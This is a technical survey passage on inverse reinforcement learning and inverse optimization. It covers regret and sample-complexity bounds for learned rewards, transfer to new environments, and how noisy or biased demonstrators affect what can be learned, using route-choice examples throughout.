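Suppose the learned reward is within ε of the true one at every state, action and step. Over H steps, any policy's value then differs by at most Hε between the two rewards. The best policy under the learned reward therefore earns at most 2Hε less true reward than the best policy under the true reward, because the learned value can be up to Hε too high for the first policy and up to Hε too low for the second. With 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 4, when values range from −20 to 20.

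An accurate feasible set doesn't provide such a reward. It contains one close to the true reward, but the learner can't tell which. Metelli and colleagues leave open how their guarantee relates to a single reward chosen by a rule such as maximum margin.

In an unchanged environment, weaker information about the learned reward can be enough. For a choice among options with linear rewards, where B is again the largest distance between the features of two options:

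| Quantity that is small | Limit on regret | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Score error, at most ε for every option | 2ε | none |
| Mismatch p | p‖θ₀‖B on average | demonstrator optimal under θ₀ |
| Distance ε between the feature expectations of the learned and demonstrated policies | ε‖θ₀‖ | demonstrator optimal under θ₀ |
| Suboptimality loss ε | none | |

The suboptimality loss does not limit regret under the true reward, because the learned reward determines the scale of the loss. Suppose two routes have features (1, 0) and (0, 0.01). The true weights are (1, 0), so the driver takes the first route. The learned weights (0, 1) also have length one, and under them the second route is better by only 0.01. The suboptimality loss is therefore 0.01, but the learner picks the second route and has a regret of 1 under the true weights.

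In their 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a regret bound for sequential problems. It requires that the environment stays the same, that features have absolute value at most b, that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and that the true reward is in the class. They multiply values by 1 − γ, which puts them on the scale of a single step, and include a regularisation term such as entropy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most ε for

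n ≥ (32b²/ε²) · ln(2d/δ),

if the trajectories are long enough for discounting to make the rest negligible. With d = 10, b = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 1.9 million trajectories of about 64 steps each. It also needs a regularisation term that makes the best policy unique, although its statement omits this condition. Without such a term, the learner may return the zero reward.

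With an entropy term of weight β, the learned policy also stays close to the demonstrator's. On average over the states the demonstrator visits, the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities sum to at most √(2ε/β), which is 0.14 for ε = 0.01 and β = 1.

### Optimising a learned reward

A low average error on training data doesn't ensure low regret, because a planner searches for high scores, and some of the highest scores may be errors. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) examines this problem.

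Suppose a learned reward is exact on 99% of the data. The other 1% are trips through a freight yard, which have a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1, so the average error is only 0.01. If the best other route has a reward of 0.9, a planner that maximises the learned reward drives through the freight yard every time, and the regret is 0.9.

The regret depends on how far the planner's choices differ from those in the data. If a policy takes every option at most C times as often as it appears in the data, the average error on the policy's choices is at most Cε, where ε is the average error on the data. If this holds for both the best policy and the learned one, the regret is at most 2Cε. The planner in the example takes the freight yard 100 times as often as it appears in the data. With C = 100, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 requires an average error on the data of at most 0.0005.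 If either policy takes an option that never appears in the data, C is infinite.

The argument applies to some losses more than others. Computing the mismatch requires finding the best option under the learned reward, so the learner would also pick the freight yard on test trips, and each pick would count as an error. A low mismatch therefore rules out this failure on trips from the same source. The failure can still occur if the environment changes, or if the planner used later searches more routes than the one used in the test.

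Another limit on the argument is that only overestimates attract the planner. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, use this to bound regret. Suppose the learned reward never exceeds the true one, and it underrates the value of the truly best policy by at most ε. Let π̂ be the best policy under the learned reward and π* the best under the true one. Then

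true value of π̂ ≥ learned value of π̂ ≥ learned value of π* ≥ true value of π* − ε.

The first inequality holds because the learned reward is never too high, the second because π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward, and the third by the assumption on ε. The regret is therefore at most ε. The first inequality fails in the freight yard, where the regret is 0.9 even though the learned reward is exactly right for the truly best route.

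### Pessimism and coverage

Zhao and colleagues designed an algorithm that meets both conditions with high probability. It works from a fixed log of n trajectories, which any policy may have produced, as long as the log also records what the demonstrator would do in each visited state. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's actions and inserts these estimates into the formula for feasible rewards. It then subtracts a penalty from every reward, with larger penalties for actions that have few recorded visits. In the freight yard example, such a penalty would lower the score of the rarely recorded route.

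The penalty also lowers the value of good policies that the log covers poorly, so the guarantee applies to a policy π only under a coverage condition. The condition uses the ratio of the probability that π reaches a given state and action at a given step to the probability that the log's policy does. The sum of these ratios over all states, actions and steps, divided by HS, must be at most a constant C. If π takes an action that the log's policy never takes in that state, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. If the log holds the demonstrator's trajectories and the demonstrator takes one action per state, C is at most 1 for the demonstrator's policy.

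For small ε, the number of trajectories required is of order

H⁴SC · ln N/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. N is the covering number of the functions V under consideration, and ln N is at most of order S. For the demonstrator's own policy, H³ replaces H⁴ if the rewards lie between −1 and 1. With 100 states, 20 steps and ε = 1, this gives about 80 million of the demonstrator's own trajectories before constants and logarithmic factors. No method can do better than order H²SC·min(S, A)/ε² in general. Zhao and colleagues conclude that learning rewards from a fixed log is not much harder than learning a policy from one with known rewards.

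They also let the learner explore the environment, which replaces C with the number of actions A. But the theorem for this case covers only errors ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. For S = 100 states, A = 4 actions and H = 20 steps, that limit is about 5 × 10⁻²⁸.

All these guarantees compare a learned reward with the feasible reward that has the same V and G, but the log does not determine V and G. If the learner sets both to zero, the learned reward is the negative penalty, which is an accurate estimate of the zero reward but useless if the driver wants to reach the depot.

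### Transfer to a new environment

Zhao and colleagues extend their result to a target environment with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The coverage ratio compares how often a policy reaches a state and action in the target environment with how often the policy that generated the log did in the original one. If this ratio never exceeds C for the best policy in the target environment, a log with on the order of H⁴SAC·ln N/ε² trajectories keeps the regret there below ε, apart from planning errors.

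In the depot example, a log of only left turns has an infinite ratio for the right turn, which is the best action after the swap. Adding right turns to the log makes C finite. The theorem then applies to both the depot reward and the left-turn reward, although the best action in the new environment is still a right turn under the first and a left turn under the second. Both rewards are estimated accurately, but the log does not show which is true.

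A demonstrator who chooses randomly, with better actions more likely, also reveals how strong the preferences are. For the maximum-entropy model, Cao and colleagues (2021) and Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved that the demonstrator's exact policy determines the reward up to potential shaping. The left-turn reward and the depot reward differ only by potential shaping, so they remain indistinguishable.

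Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this isn't enough for transfer. They consider environments with safety constraints, such as a limit on how often a policy may enter certain states. For all the rewards that fit the demonstrator to lead to the same policy in every slightly different environment and under all constraint limits, each must equal the true reward up to a constant. This result holds under conditions that the entropy model satisfies.

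A restricted set of features can make this possible. It is enough that no non-zero reward built from the features equals a combination of shaping terms and safety costs. In the depot example without discounting, a learner can identify the reward if its only feature is being at the depot, but not if left turns are a second feature. A learner that knows the transition probabilities can check the condition by computing the ranks of a few matrices. The condition does not help with tolls, because rewards A and B agree on every route in the old city and a tunnel with a toll is a new option.

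Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested transfer on a grid of 36 cells. The true reward was 0.5 in two cells and 0 elsewhere, and the demonstrator could spend at most 2% of the discounted time in each of two areas. They learned rewards from the demonstrator's exact behaviour, so the results contain no sampling error, and then lifted the limits. One reward class had a feature for each of the 20 boundary cells and met the rank condition. The other had a feature for all 36 cells and did not. The losses include entropy:

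| Safety limits during learning | Features | Loss with limits | Loss after lifting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Included | 36 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0017 |
| Ignored | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignored | 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

A learner who ignores the limits has to attribute the demonstrator's caution to low rewards in the two areas, and those low rewards remain when the limits are removed. Of the two rewards learned this way, the one with 36 features had a tenth of the other's loss in the original environment but twice the other's loss in the new one. The experiment used a single grid and changed only the limits, but it shows that a reward that performs better in the training environment can perform worse in a new one.

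### Sampling rewards from a posterior

If the demonstrations leave many rewards possible, a learner can test a policy under a sample of them. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a bound on regret. Their method needs a prior, a probability distribution over rewards chosen before seeing the data, and a Boltzmann-rational model of the demonstrator. Together with the demonstrations, these determine a posterior, which gives higher probability to rewards that explain the demonstrated actions better. For a given policy, the learner proceeds as follows:

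1. Draw N rewards from the posterior, with the absolute values of the weights summing to 1.
2. For each reward, find the best policy and compute how much value the given policy loses compared with it.
3. Sort the N losses.
4. Report a loss slightly above the desired quantile, to allow for the limited number of samples.

For the α-quantile, the reported loss is the one at position

Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½,

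rounded up, where z = 1.645 for δ = 0.05. Brown and Niekum ran a random walk of 10,000 steps through the space of weights, dropped the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves about 495 rewards. For α = 0.95, the reported loss is then the 478th smallest.

For the log at hand, and given the prior and the choice model, the regret is below the reported loss with at least 95% probability. Here δ is only the probability that sampling noise makes the reported loss too low. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because every step of the random walk requires solving a planning problem.

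In the first experiment, they generated 200 grids of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight terrain types with unknown rewards, and a move went in the intended direction 70% of the time. The demonstrations were optimal and 100 steps long, with γ = 0.9. The policy under evaluation came from an algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which allowed a comparison with Syed and Schapire's bound. The table gives the average results for each bound:

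| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99-quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |

Regret in these grids cannot exceed 10, so Syed and Schapire's bound is uninformative even after nine demonstrations. Brown and Niekum calculate that this bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that their method achieves with one. The formula printed in their paper gives a bound of 102 instead of 142.6 for one demonstration, and about 11,800 demonstrations instead of 23,146 to reach 0.94, but this hardly affects the comparison.

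The second experiment used a driving simulator with three lanes and the option to drive off the road. The only demonstration was a record of 100 steps of safe driving with random lane changes. Brown and Niekum used it to rank three policies, and compared their bound with one that uses only the largest difference in average features:

| Policy | Collisions | Feature bound | 0.95-quantile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
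| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature bound ranks the safe policy last because it spends its time in the right lane, while the demonstrator used all three lanes. Collisions are rare compared with lane positions, so they contribute little to the feature differences. The posterior also uses the demonstrator's choices. Because the demonstrator keeps avoiding cars, the posterior gives low probability to rewards that ignore collisions, so the quantile bound ranks the three policies correctly.

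The bound on regret can be too low if the assumed temperature is wrong. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, a model that assumed the demonstrator's choices were nearly optimal often underestimated the regret.

The prior matters just as much. In the grid experiment, Brown and Niekum drew the true weights uniformly and gave the learner a uniform prior, so the 98% applies to a prior that matches how the true rewards were generated. They leave other priors to future work.

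With enough informative demonstrations, the choice of prior usually matters less, but not where two rewards explain every demonstration equally well. Suppose the learner's prior gives a probability of 3% to reward A, which penalises tolls, and 97% to reward B, which penalises the bridge. Both assign the same probability to every log from the old city, so these logs never change the percentages. After the toll moves to the tunnel, a policy that takes the tunnel has a regret of 12 under A and 0 under B. The 0.95-quantile of regret is 0, even if A is true. With equal prior probabilities it would be 12. For the quantile to reflect the possible regret, the prior must therefore give more than 5% in total to the rewards under which the policy does badly, if one of them may be true. If the feature map omits tolls, A has zero probability, and the 0.95-quantile is 0 however many demonstrations the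 learner collects in the old city.

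## Demonstrators who make random errors

Most of the bounds on mismatch assume that the driver always takes the best route under the true reward. But a driver occasionally misses a turn, and a GPS receiver occasionally records the wrong street. Random errors like these are slips by the demonstrator or noise in the measurements, scattered around choices that are mostly right.

Slips and measurement noise can look the same in a log, but Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out that they require different predictions. If the errors come from the receiver, the learner should predict the route the driver actually took. If they come from the driver, a forecast of the driver's behaviour should include them, although a planner that acts on the learned reward should still avoid them.

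### The best reward in the class

Suppose the driver makes the same commute twice, first by the motorway and then by the coast road. If z is the feature difference between the two roads, the first trip requires θ·z ≥ 0 and the second requires θ·z ≤ 0, so the only weights consistent with both trips are those that score the roads equally. A few conflicts like this leave no useful weights. The d/n bound of Fatemi and colleagues then no longer applies, because it requires a consistent reward.

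The learner can still minimise the average loss. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical loss of every reward in the class is within ε of its expected loss. Let θ̂ have the lowest empirical loss and θ⋆ the lowest expected loss. Then

expected loss of θ̂ ≤ empirical loss of θ̂ + ε ≤ empirical loss of θ⋆ + ε ≤ expected loss of θ⋆ + 2ε.

For linear rewards, ε is typically of order √(d/n), which is 0.14 for the driver, ignoring constant factors. The expected loss of θ⋆ does not shrink with more data. If the driver slips on 20% of trips, even the true reward has a mismatch of 0.2, because new demonstrations contain slips too.

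The rate is slower because random errors weaken the evidence. If the driver never errs, one wrong prediction rules out a reward. Otherwise, the learner has to compare the error rates of different rewards, such as 20% and 22%, and chance differences between such rates shrink only like 1/√n.

### Noise conditions that restore the faster rate

A limit on the slip rate can bring back the 1/n rate. Suppose each trip offers two routes and the driver takes the right one with probability at least 0.8 in every context. Consider a rival reward that picks the wrong route on a share r of trips. It fits the log at least as well as the true reward only if at least half of the recorded trips on which the two disagree are slips. A Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality, limits the probability of this to (1 − 0.2r)ⁿ. For a list of K rewards that includes the true one, the union bound then gives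 with probability at least 1 − δ

share of wrong picks ≤ 5(ln K + ln(1/δ))/n.

This is five times the limit for a driver who never errs. For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the limits on the share of wrong picks are:

| Driver and argument | n = 500 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No slips | 0.034 | 0.0003 |
| 20% slips, limit on the slip rate | 0.17 | 0.0017 |
| 20% slips, best-in-class guarantee | 0.44 | 0.044 |

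In the last row, 2ε is 0.26 at 500 trips. A wrong pick raises the probability of a mismatch on that trip from 0.2 to 0.8, so the share of wrong picks is at most 0.26/0.6, or about 0.43.

Statisticians call such a limit on the slip rate Massart's noise condition. Under this condition, with two routes per trip, the error bound for linear rewards shrinks at a rate of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. The factor of 5 rises to 200 at a slip rate of 45% and grows without bound as the slip rate approaches 50%.

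Near-ties can violate the condition, because a driver who is almost indifferent may take either route with probability close to 1/2. Tsybakov's condition allows such contexts if they are rare. If the share of contexts where the two probabilities differ by less than t is of order tᵃ, the excess mismatch shrinks like n^(−(1+a)/(2+a)), up to logarithmic factors. This is the slow rate, n^(−1/2), for a = 0 and n^(−2/3) for a = 1, and it approaches 1/n as a grows.

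*Outperformance Inverse Optimization* recovers a rate of d/n, up to logarithmic factors, by changing the aim of training. Kitaoka looks for weights whose best option is at least as good as the demonstrated one on every feature. The demonstrations can be suboptimal, provided that some weights achieve this in every context. A missed turn that makes a trip both longer and more expensive meets this condition, but a mistaken turn onto a slower, cheaper route does not. In 14 of 15 comparisons, training for this aim was better than training on the suboptimality loss at predicting options that outperform the demonstrated ones in this sense. However, the new loss is not convex, so training can stop at a poor local minimum.

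### More data can confirm the wrong weights

Finding the linear reward with the fewest mismatches on noisy demonstrations is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Learners therefore minimise losses that are easier to optimise, but some of these are lowest for the wrong reward when the demonstrator makes random errors.

Suppose every trip offers the same two routes, and the correct one is ten minutes faster but one kilometre longer. With time and distance both counted negatively, the correct route's features minus the other's are (10, −1). The true weights are (1, 0), so only time matters, and the driver chooses the wrong route on 20% of trips. Under the true weights, each wrong choice has a suboptimality loss of 10 and each correct choice has none, so the mean loss is 2. The wrong weights (0, 1), which count only distance, give a loss of 1 on the 80% of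 trips where the driver chose correctly and 0 on the rest, so the mean loss is 0.8.

A learner who compares these two weight vectors by their suboptimality loss will pick the wrong one if the log is long enough. The true weights have the lower empirical loss only if fewer than one trip in eleven is a slip, which is the case in 11% of ten-trip logs but in fewer than one in a billion 500-trip logs. If the learner may choose any weight vector of length one, the loss is lowest when the weights are proportional to (1, 10). The two routes then tie, so the loss is zero whichever route the driver takes.

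Other losses rank the two directions correctly:

| Mean loss | True direction (1, 0) | Wrong direction (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Suboptimality loss, weights of length one | 2 | 0.8 |
| Squared distance between predicted and recorded features | 20.2 | 80.8 |
| Hinge loss, best length of the weights | 0.4 | 1 |
| Negative log-likelihood, best length of the weights, T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

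The suboptimality loss fails because it measures each error by the difference in score under the candidate weights, and the wrong weights make that difference very small. If the modeller measured time in units of ten minutes, the loss of the true weights would fall to 0.2 and the ranking of the two weight vectors would reverse, even though the driver's behaviour would be the same.

### Consistent estimators and their computing cost

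Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, asked which estimators become accurate as the number of noisy demonstrations grows. They call an estimator "risk consistent" if its expected prediction error approaches the lowest possible in the model class, and "estimation consistent" if its parameters approach the true ones.

Their own estimator minimises the mean squared distance between each recorded decision and the nearest decision that is optimal under the candidate parameters. It is risk consistent if the demonstrator's objective is strictly convex. For other convex problems, they prove a weaker result, in which predictions may be optimal only to within a fixed tolerance. The estimated parameters also converge to the true ones if different parameters lead to different decisions, ties have probability zero, and the noise has mean zero and is independent of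 the context and the optimal decision.

Two older estimators are inconsistent under noise. One minimises violations of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard equations for a constrained optimum, and the other minimises violations of a variational inequality. Both lead to easily solved convex problems, but they measure how suboptimal a noisy decision is, whereas the noise shifts the decision itself. For linear rewards, the second method's loss equals the suboptimality loss, so it also gives the wrong ranking in the two-route example.

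The noise conditions suit errors in measuring the demonstrator's decisions better than the demonstrator's own slips. In a linear problem, the best option is usually a corner of the set of options. A slip can only move the decision from that corner to another point in the set, so these slips cannot average to zero. Measurement errors can, because a noisy measurement can fall outside the set.

Computing the distance estimator is NP-hard even if the demonstrator's own problem is convex. Aswani and colleagues propose two algorithms. The first solves a convex problem at every point on a grid of parameter values. They consider this practical for up to about five parameters. With 20 values for each of the driver's ten weights, it would have to solve about 10¹³ problems.

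The second algorithm first averages the decisions from similar contexts to remove noise and then fits the parameters to the averages. It runs in polynomial time, but it requires a strictly convex objective that is linear in the parameters, and it needs much more data. The proof bounds the averaging error by n^(−1/(18m)) for large n, where n is the number of demonstrations and m is the number of context variables. Even with one variable, halving this bound takes about 262,000 times as many demonstrations. Aswani and colleagues leave the exact convergence rates of both algorithms open.

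### A worst case over nearby distributions

Consistency only describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues give a guarantee for finite samples by allowing for every distribution of demonstrations close to the recorded one. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The learner picks the weights with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions within a chosen radius. If the distribution of error-free choices lies within that radius with probability at least 1 − δ, then with at least the same probability the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the expected loss on new error-free choices.

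The radius must be at least the sum of two terms. The first is a known upper bound on the distance between the noisy and the error-free distributions, which does not shrink with more data. The second covers sampling error. In the version used with linear objectives, this second term shrinks like n^(−1/D), where n is the number of demonstrations and D > 2 is the total number of coordinates in a context and a decision. With D = 12, halving the term takes 4,096 times as many demonstrations.

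This robust approach does not correct the ranking in the two-route example. The feature vectors of the two routes are about 10.05 apart and the driver slips on 20% of trips, so the noise term is 2.01. Ignoring sampling error, the ball therefore covers slip rates from 0 to 40%. The worst-case loss is 4 for the true weights and 1 for the wrong ones. These are valid upper bounds on the losses without slips, which are 0 and 1 respectively, but the learner would still choose the wrong weights because their bound is lower.

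The same paper proposes a bounded rationality loss, which counts suboptimality only above a tolerance. The learner can estimate the tolerance as the smallest one that explains every recorded choice. In the example, the true weights need a tolerance of 10 and the wrong ones a tolerance of 1, so this method also picks the wrong weights.

For linear objectives and convex sets of options, the robust problem reduces to one convex programme, or to 2d of them if the largest absolute weight must equal 1. For quadratic objectives, even computing the worst-case loss of one candidate is NP-hard, so Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use a convex approximation. In their experiments, the robust method often predicted new decisions better than the older methods.

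### When max-margin losses are inconsistent

The hinge loss ranked the two directions correctly in the table, but max-margin losses can fail with more than two options. In *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022) studied losses of the kind used in maximum margin planning. They call a loss consistent if minimising it with unlimited data and unrestricted scores always leads to the option with the lowest expected planning loss.

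If every wrong option has a planning loss of 1, the max-margin loss is consistent only when some option has a probability of at least 1/2 in every context. Suppose the driver takes route A on 40% of trips and routes B and C on 30% each. If B and C score 0 and A scores a, with a between 0 and 1, the mean max-margin loss is

0.4(1 − a) + 0.6(1 + a) = 1 + 0.2a.

This is lowest at a = 0, where all three routes tie. If the driver took A on 60% of trips, the mean would be 1 − 0.2a, and the learner would give A the higher score.

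Grading the planning loss helps only in some cases. For consistency, the planning loss must be a distance, and for any three options there must be an option z that lies between each pair, so that L(y, y′) = L(y, z) + L(z, y′). Three separate routes of 40 segments fail this condition if all routes have equal length, because z would have to share 20 segments with each, or 60 in total. It is not known whether the condition is sufficient. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove consistency for distances along a tree, such as the difference between two departure times. If one option always has a probability of at least 1/2, any distance gives consistency.

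Nowak-Vila and colleagues also propose a fix. The usual loss takes a maximum over all probability distributions on the options, whereas their restricted loss considers only those for which the demonstrated option is the best prediction. The restricted loss is consistent for the simple count of errors. The max-min-margin loss, from earlier work, is consistent for every planning loss but is more complicated to compute.

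These results allow any scores, but a learner with linear rewards can go wrong even with two routes per trip. Suppose the right route's features minus the wrong route's are (10, 0) on a quarter of trips, (1, 5) on another quarter and (1, −1) on the remaining half. The true weights (1, 0) rank the right route first on every trip. If the driver mistakenly takes the wrong route on 20% of each kind of trip, the mean hinge loss is lowest at the weights (0.1, 0.18), which pick the wrong route on half of all trips. Without these errors, minimising the hinge loss would give weights that pick the right route on every trip. The example adapts a construction that Long and Servedio published in 2010.

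### The demonstrator's total suboptimality

Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, bound the total regret of a learner who recommends a route on each trip and then sees what the driver does. They measure regret against the routes that the driver actually took, slips included. Let Δ be the total true reward that the driver loses through slips over n trips. With bounded weights and features, the regret is at most of order

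d ln n + √(Δ d ln n).

The contexts don't have to come from a distribution, and the learner doesn't need to know Δ. The algorithm, MetaGrad, runs a Newton-type method with about ln n step sizes in parallel and combines their answers according to past performance.

The added term comes from the quantities a = (θₜ − θ₀)·(φ(ŷ) − φ(y)), where ŷ is the recommended route and y the driver's route on trip t. Their sum is an upper bound on the regret. If the driver chooses optimally, a cannot be negative, because ŷ is best under θₜ and y is best under θ₀. If the driver's route is worse than the best one by s under θ₀, a is still at least −s. With features scaled so that a lies between −1 and 1, this gives a² ≤ a + 2s, and summing over trips gives Σa² ≤ Σa + 2Δ. MetaGrad guarantees that Σa is at most of order √(d ln n · Σa²) + d ln n. Substituting the inequality for Σa² and solving for Σa gives the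 regret bound.

If the driver slips on 20% of 500 trips and loses 0.1 each time, Δ is 10, and the two terms are 62 and 25 before constants. If the slips continue at this rate, Δ grows in proportion to n, so the second term per trip shrinks like √(d ln n/n). This is again the slow rate, up to a logarithm, but the factor √(Δ/n) makes it small when the driver slips rarely or loses little each time.

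To compare the learner with a driver who makes no errors, we have to add Δ to the regret. In the two-route example, a learner that follows subgradients of the suboptimality loss ends up with weights that fluctuate around (1, 10), where the two routes tie. It recommends the slower route on about 20% of trips, so it does as well as the driver but loses an average of 2 per trip compared with the best route.

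Several algorithms have regret bounds that do not grow with n when demonstrators never err. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) improved the best of these bounds from order d to order √d, which no method can beat except by a constant factor. With weights and actions of length at most 1, the expected regret is at most 2²¹√d. For d = 10 this bound is 6.6 million, which is more than the largest possible regret until there are about 3.3 million trips. Sakaue leaves suboptimal demonstrations for future work.

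### Scenario bounds that allow violations

The scenario approach can also handle slips if the learner discards some demonstrations. Campi and Garatti proved in 2011 that a learner may remove k of the n constraints by any rule, provided the final solution violates all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, a new constraint is then violated with probability at most ε if

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, with i from 0 to k + d − 1.

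The first factor allows for the learner's freedom to choose which constraints to remove. For k = 0 the formula is the original scenario bound. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, it gives:

| Trips in the log | Trips discarded | Limit on set-level mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.071 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.38 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.22 |

If the learner discards a fixed share of trips, the limit approaches that share as the log grows. The learner must choose k in advance or divide δ among the values of k it might use. Finding the smallest set of trips to discard is computationally hard, but the bound also holds for a simple rule that discards more than necessary. In later work, Garatti and Campi allow violations but penalise them through slack variables, as in maximum margin planning, and base the limit on the number of demonstrations whose constraints are tight or violated.

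### When errors reveal preferences

Random errors can also be informative. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with two routes, the probability p of taking the better one satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (difference in reward)/T.

A slip rate of 20% therefore means that the routes differ by 1.39T, and a slip rate of 1% means 4.60T.

In the example with minutes and tolls, a driver who never errs reveals only that a dollar is worth between 2.5 and 5 minutes, however often the same two choices recur. A driver who sometimes errs might refuse to pay $4 to save 10 minutes 73% of the time, and pay $3 to save 15 minutes 88% of the time. The reward differences are then about 1 and 2 in units of T. If a minute is worth u and a dollar v, then 4v − 10u = 1 and 15u − 3v = 2, so a dollar is worth about 3.2 minutes.

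If the choice model is right, maximum likelihood uses this information. The excess KL divergence can then shrink like d/n, as in the fast-rate theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, even though no reward is consistent with the log. The model also allows the driver to take the best option only rarely. With 999 alternatives that each score 5T less, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the best route on only 13% of trips. The max-margin loss with equal planning losses would make all the routes tie, while the likelihood would still identify the best one.

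This advantage depends on slips becoming rarer as the difference in reward grows. In the example with three kinds of trips, the driver slipped at the same rate on all of them. Maximum likelihood still ranks the right route first on every trip, but on half of the trips it gives that route a probability of only 52%, while the driver takes it 80% of the time.

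## Demonstrators who are systematically suboptimal

Unlike a random slip, a systematic error goes in the same direction whenever the same situation arises, so more demonstrations only confirm it.

Suppose that under the driver's true reward a dollar of toll counts as much as two minutes, but the driver always acts as if it counted as much as four. On every trip, the driver can take a free road or pay a $4 toll to save s minutes, where s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 24. The toll road is truly better when s exceeds 8, but the driver takes it only when s exceeds 16. On one third of trips, s falls between 8 and 16, so the driver wrongly takes the free road and loses the equivalent of s − 8 minutes, which averages 4. The average loss over all trips is about 1.33 minutes.

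A reward function that values a dollar at four minutes predicts all of these choices, so it is consistent with any log of them and passes any held-out test. With ten features, the scenario bound limits the set-level mismatch to 0.031 after 500 trips and to 0.0003 after 50,000. Both limits are correct, but the regret converges to 1.33.

The model is even well-specified, because some reward in the class reproduces the driver's behaviour exactly. If the driver is Boltzmann-rational around the biased weights, the best KL divergence in the class is zero, and the fast-rate theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that the learned model approaches the driver's behaviour at the rate 1/n. These bounds all concern agreement with the demonstrator. To limit regret by the mismatch p, we had to assume that the demonstrator is optimal under θ₀. Without that assumption, the limit on average regret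 becomes

regret of the learner ≤ regret of the demonstrator + p‖θ₀‖B,

because the two differ only on trips where they choose different routes. More data can shrink the second term but not the first.

In a new environment, a planner using the learned reward can do worse than the demonstrator. Suppose the driver overweights tolls only when paying cash, and a new city bills drivers monthly. The driver would weigh tolls correctly there, but the planner would still count a dollar as four minutes.

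### The floor under misspecification

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind for sequential problems. Their learner chooses which of several environments the demonstrator performs in next, and looks for one reward that works in all of them. Rewards are linear, and the demonstrator maximises value plus entropy.

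The main theorems assume that the demonstrator acts on the true weights θ₀. An appendix lets the demonstrator act on slightly different weights θ̃, which are the same in every environment. Let ε₀ be the most that the demonstrator loses in any environment by using θ̃ instead of θ₀. Once the learner has enough demonstrations for a first reliable estimate, its regret in each environment is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

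(estimation error) + ε₀.

With Villin and colleagues' selection rule, the estimation error shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. They conclude that the learned reward transfers as well as the expert does, and that no number of demonstrations removes the remaining bias.

The proof treats θ̃ as the weights to estimate, since the demonstrations are well-specified for θ̃. It then adds the distance from θ̃ to θ₀, and the value lost is roughly quadratic in the total distance. The proof adds the two errors crudely, which puts a factor of about 16 in front of ε₀. With unlimited data, the learned policy equals the demonstrator's own, which loses at most ε₀.

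The lemma covers only tiny biases. In the directions that the demonstrations can reveal, θ̃ must lie within 1/R of θ₀, where R = bH(H + 1)/T and b bounds the length of the feature vector at each step. In the paper's experiments, H = 100, T = 0.05 and b = 1, so R is 202,000 and weights of length up to 1 may be off by at most 0.000005. The quadratic approximation requires θ̃ to be this close to θ₀, but the floor does not, as the toll example shows. The lemma also excludes the driver whose bias disappears with monthly billing, because θ̃ must explain the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment.

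### How much a wrong model matters

A small bias can be almost harmless. If the driver counted a dollar as 2.2 minutes instead of 2, wrong choices would occur only on trips with s between 8 and 8.8, and each would lose at most 0.8. For a driver who counts a dollar as w minutes, the average loss is (4w − 8)²/48. At w = 2.2, the bias is a tenth as large as at w = 4, but the average loss is a hundredth as large, at 0.013. The loss shrinks faster than the bias because a small bias changes the choice only in near-ties, where a wrong choice loses little.

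Villin and colleagues find the same pattern for a wrong temperature. A demonstrator whose inverse temperature 1/T is 10% higher than the learner assumes acts as if every weight were multiplied by 1.1. The bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 10% mismatch contributes a factor of 0.01. A planner that ignores entropy loses nothing, because rescaling the weights doesn't change which route is best.

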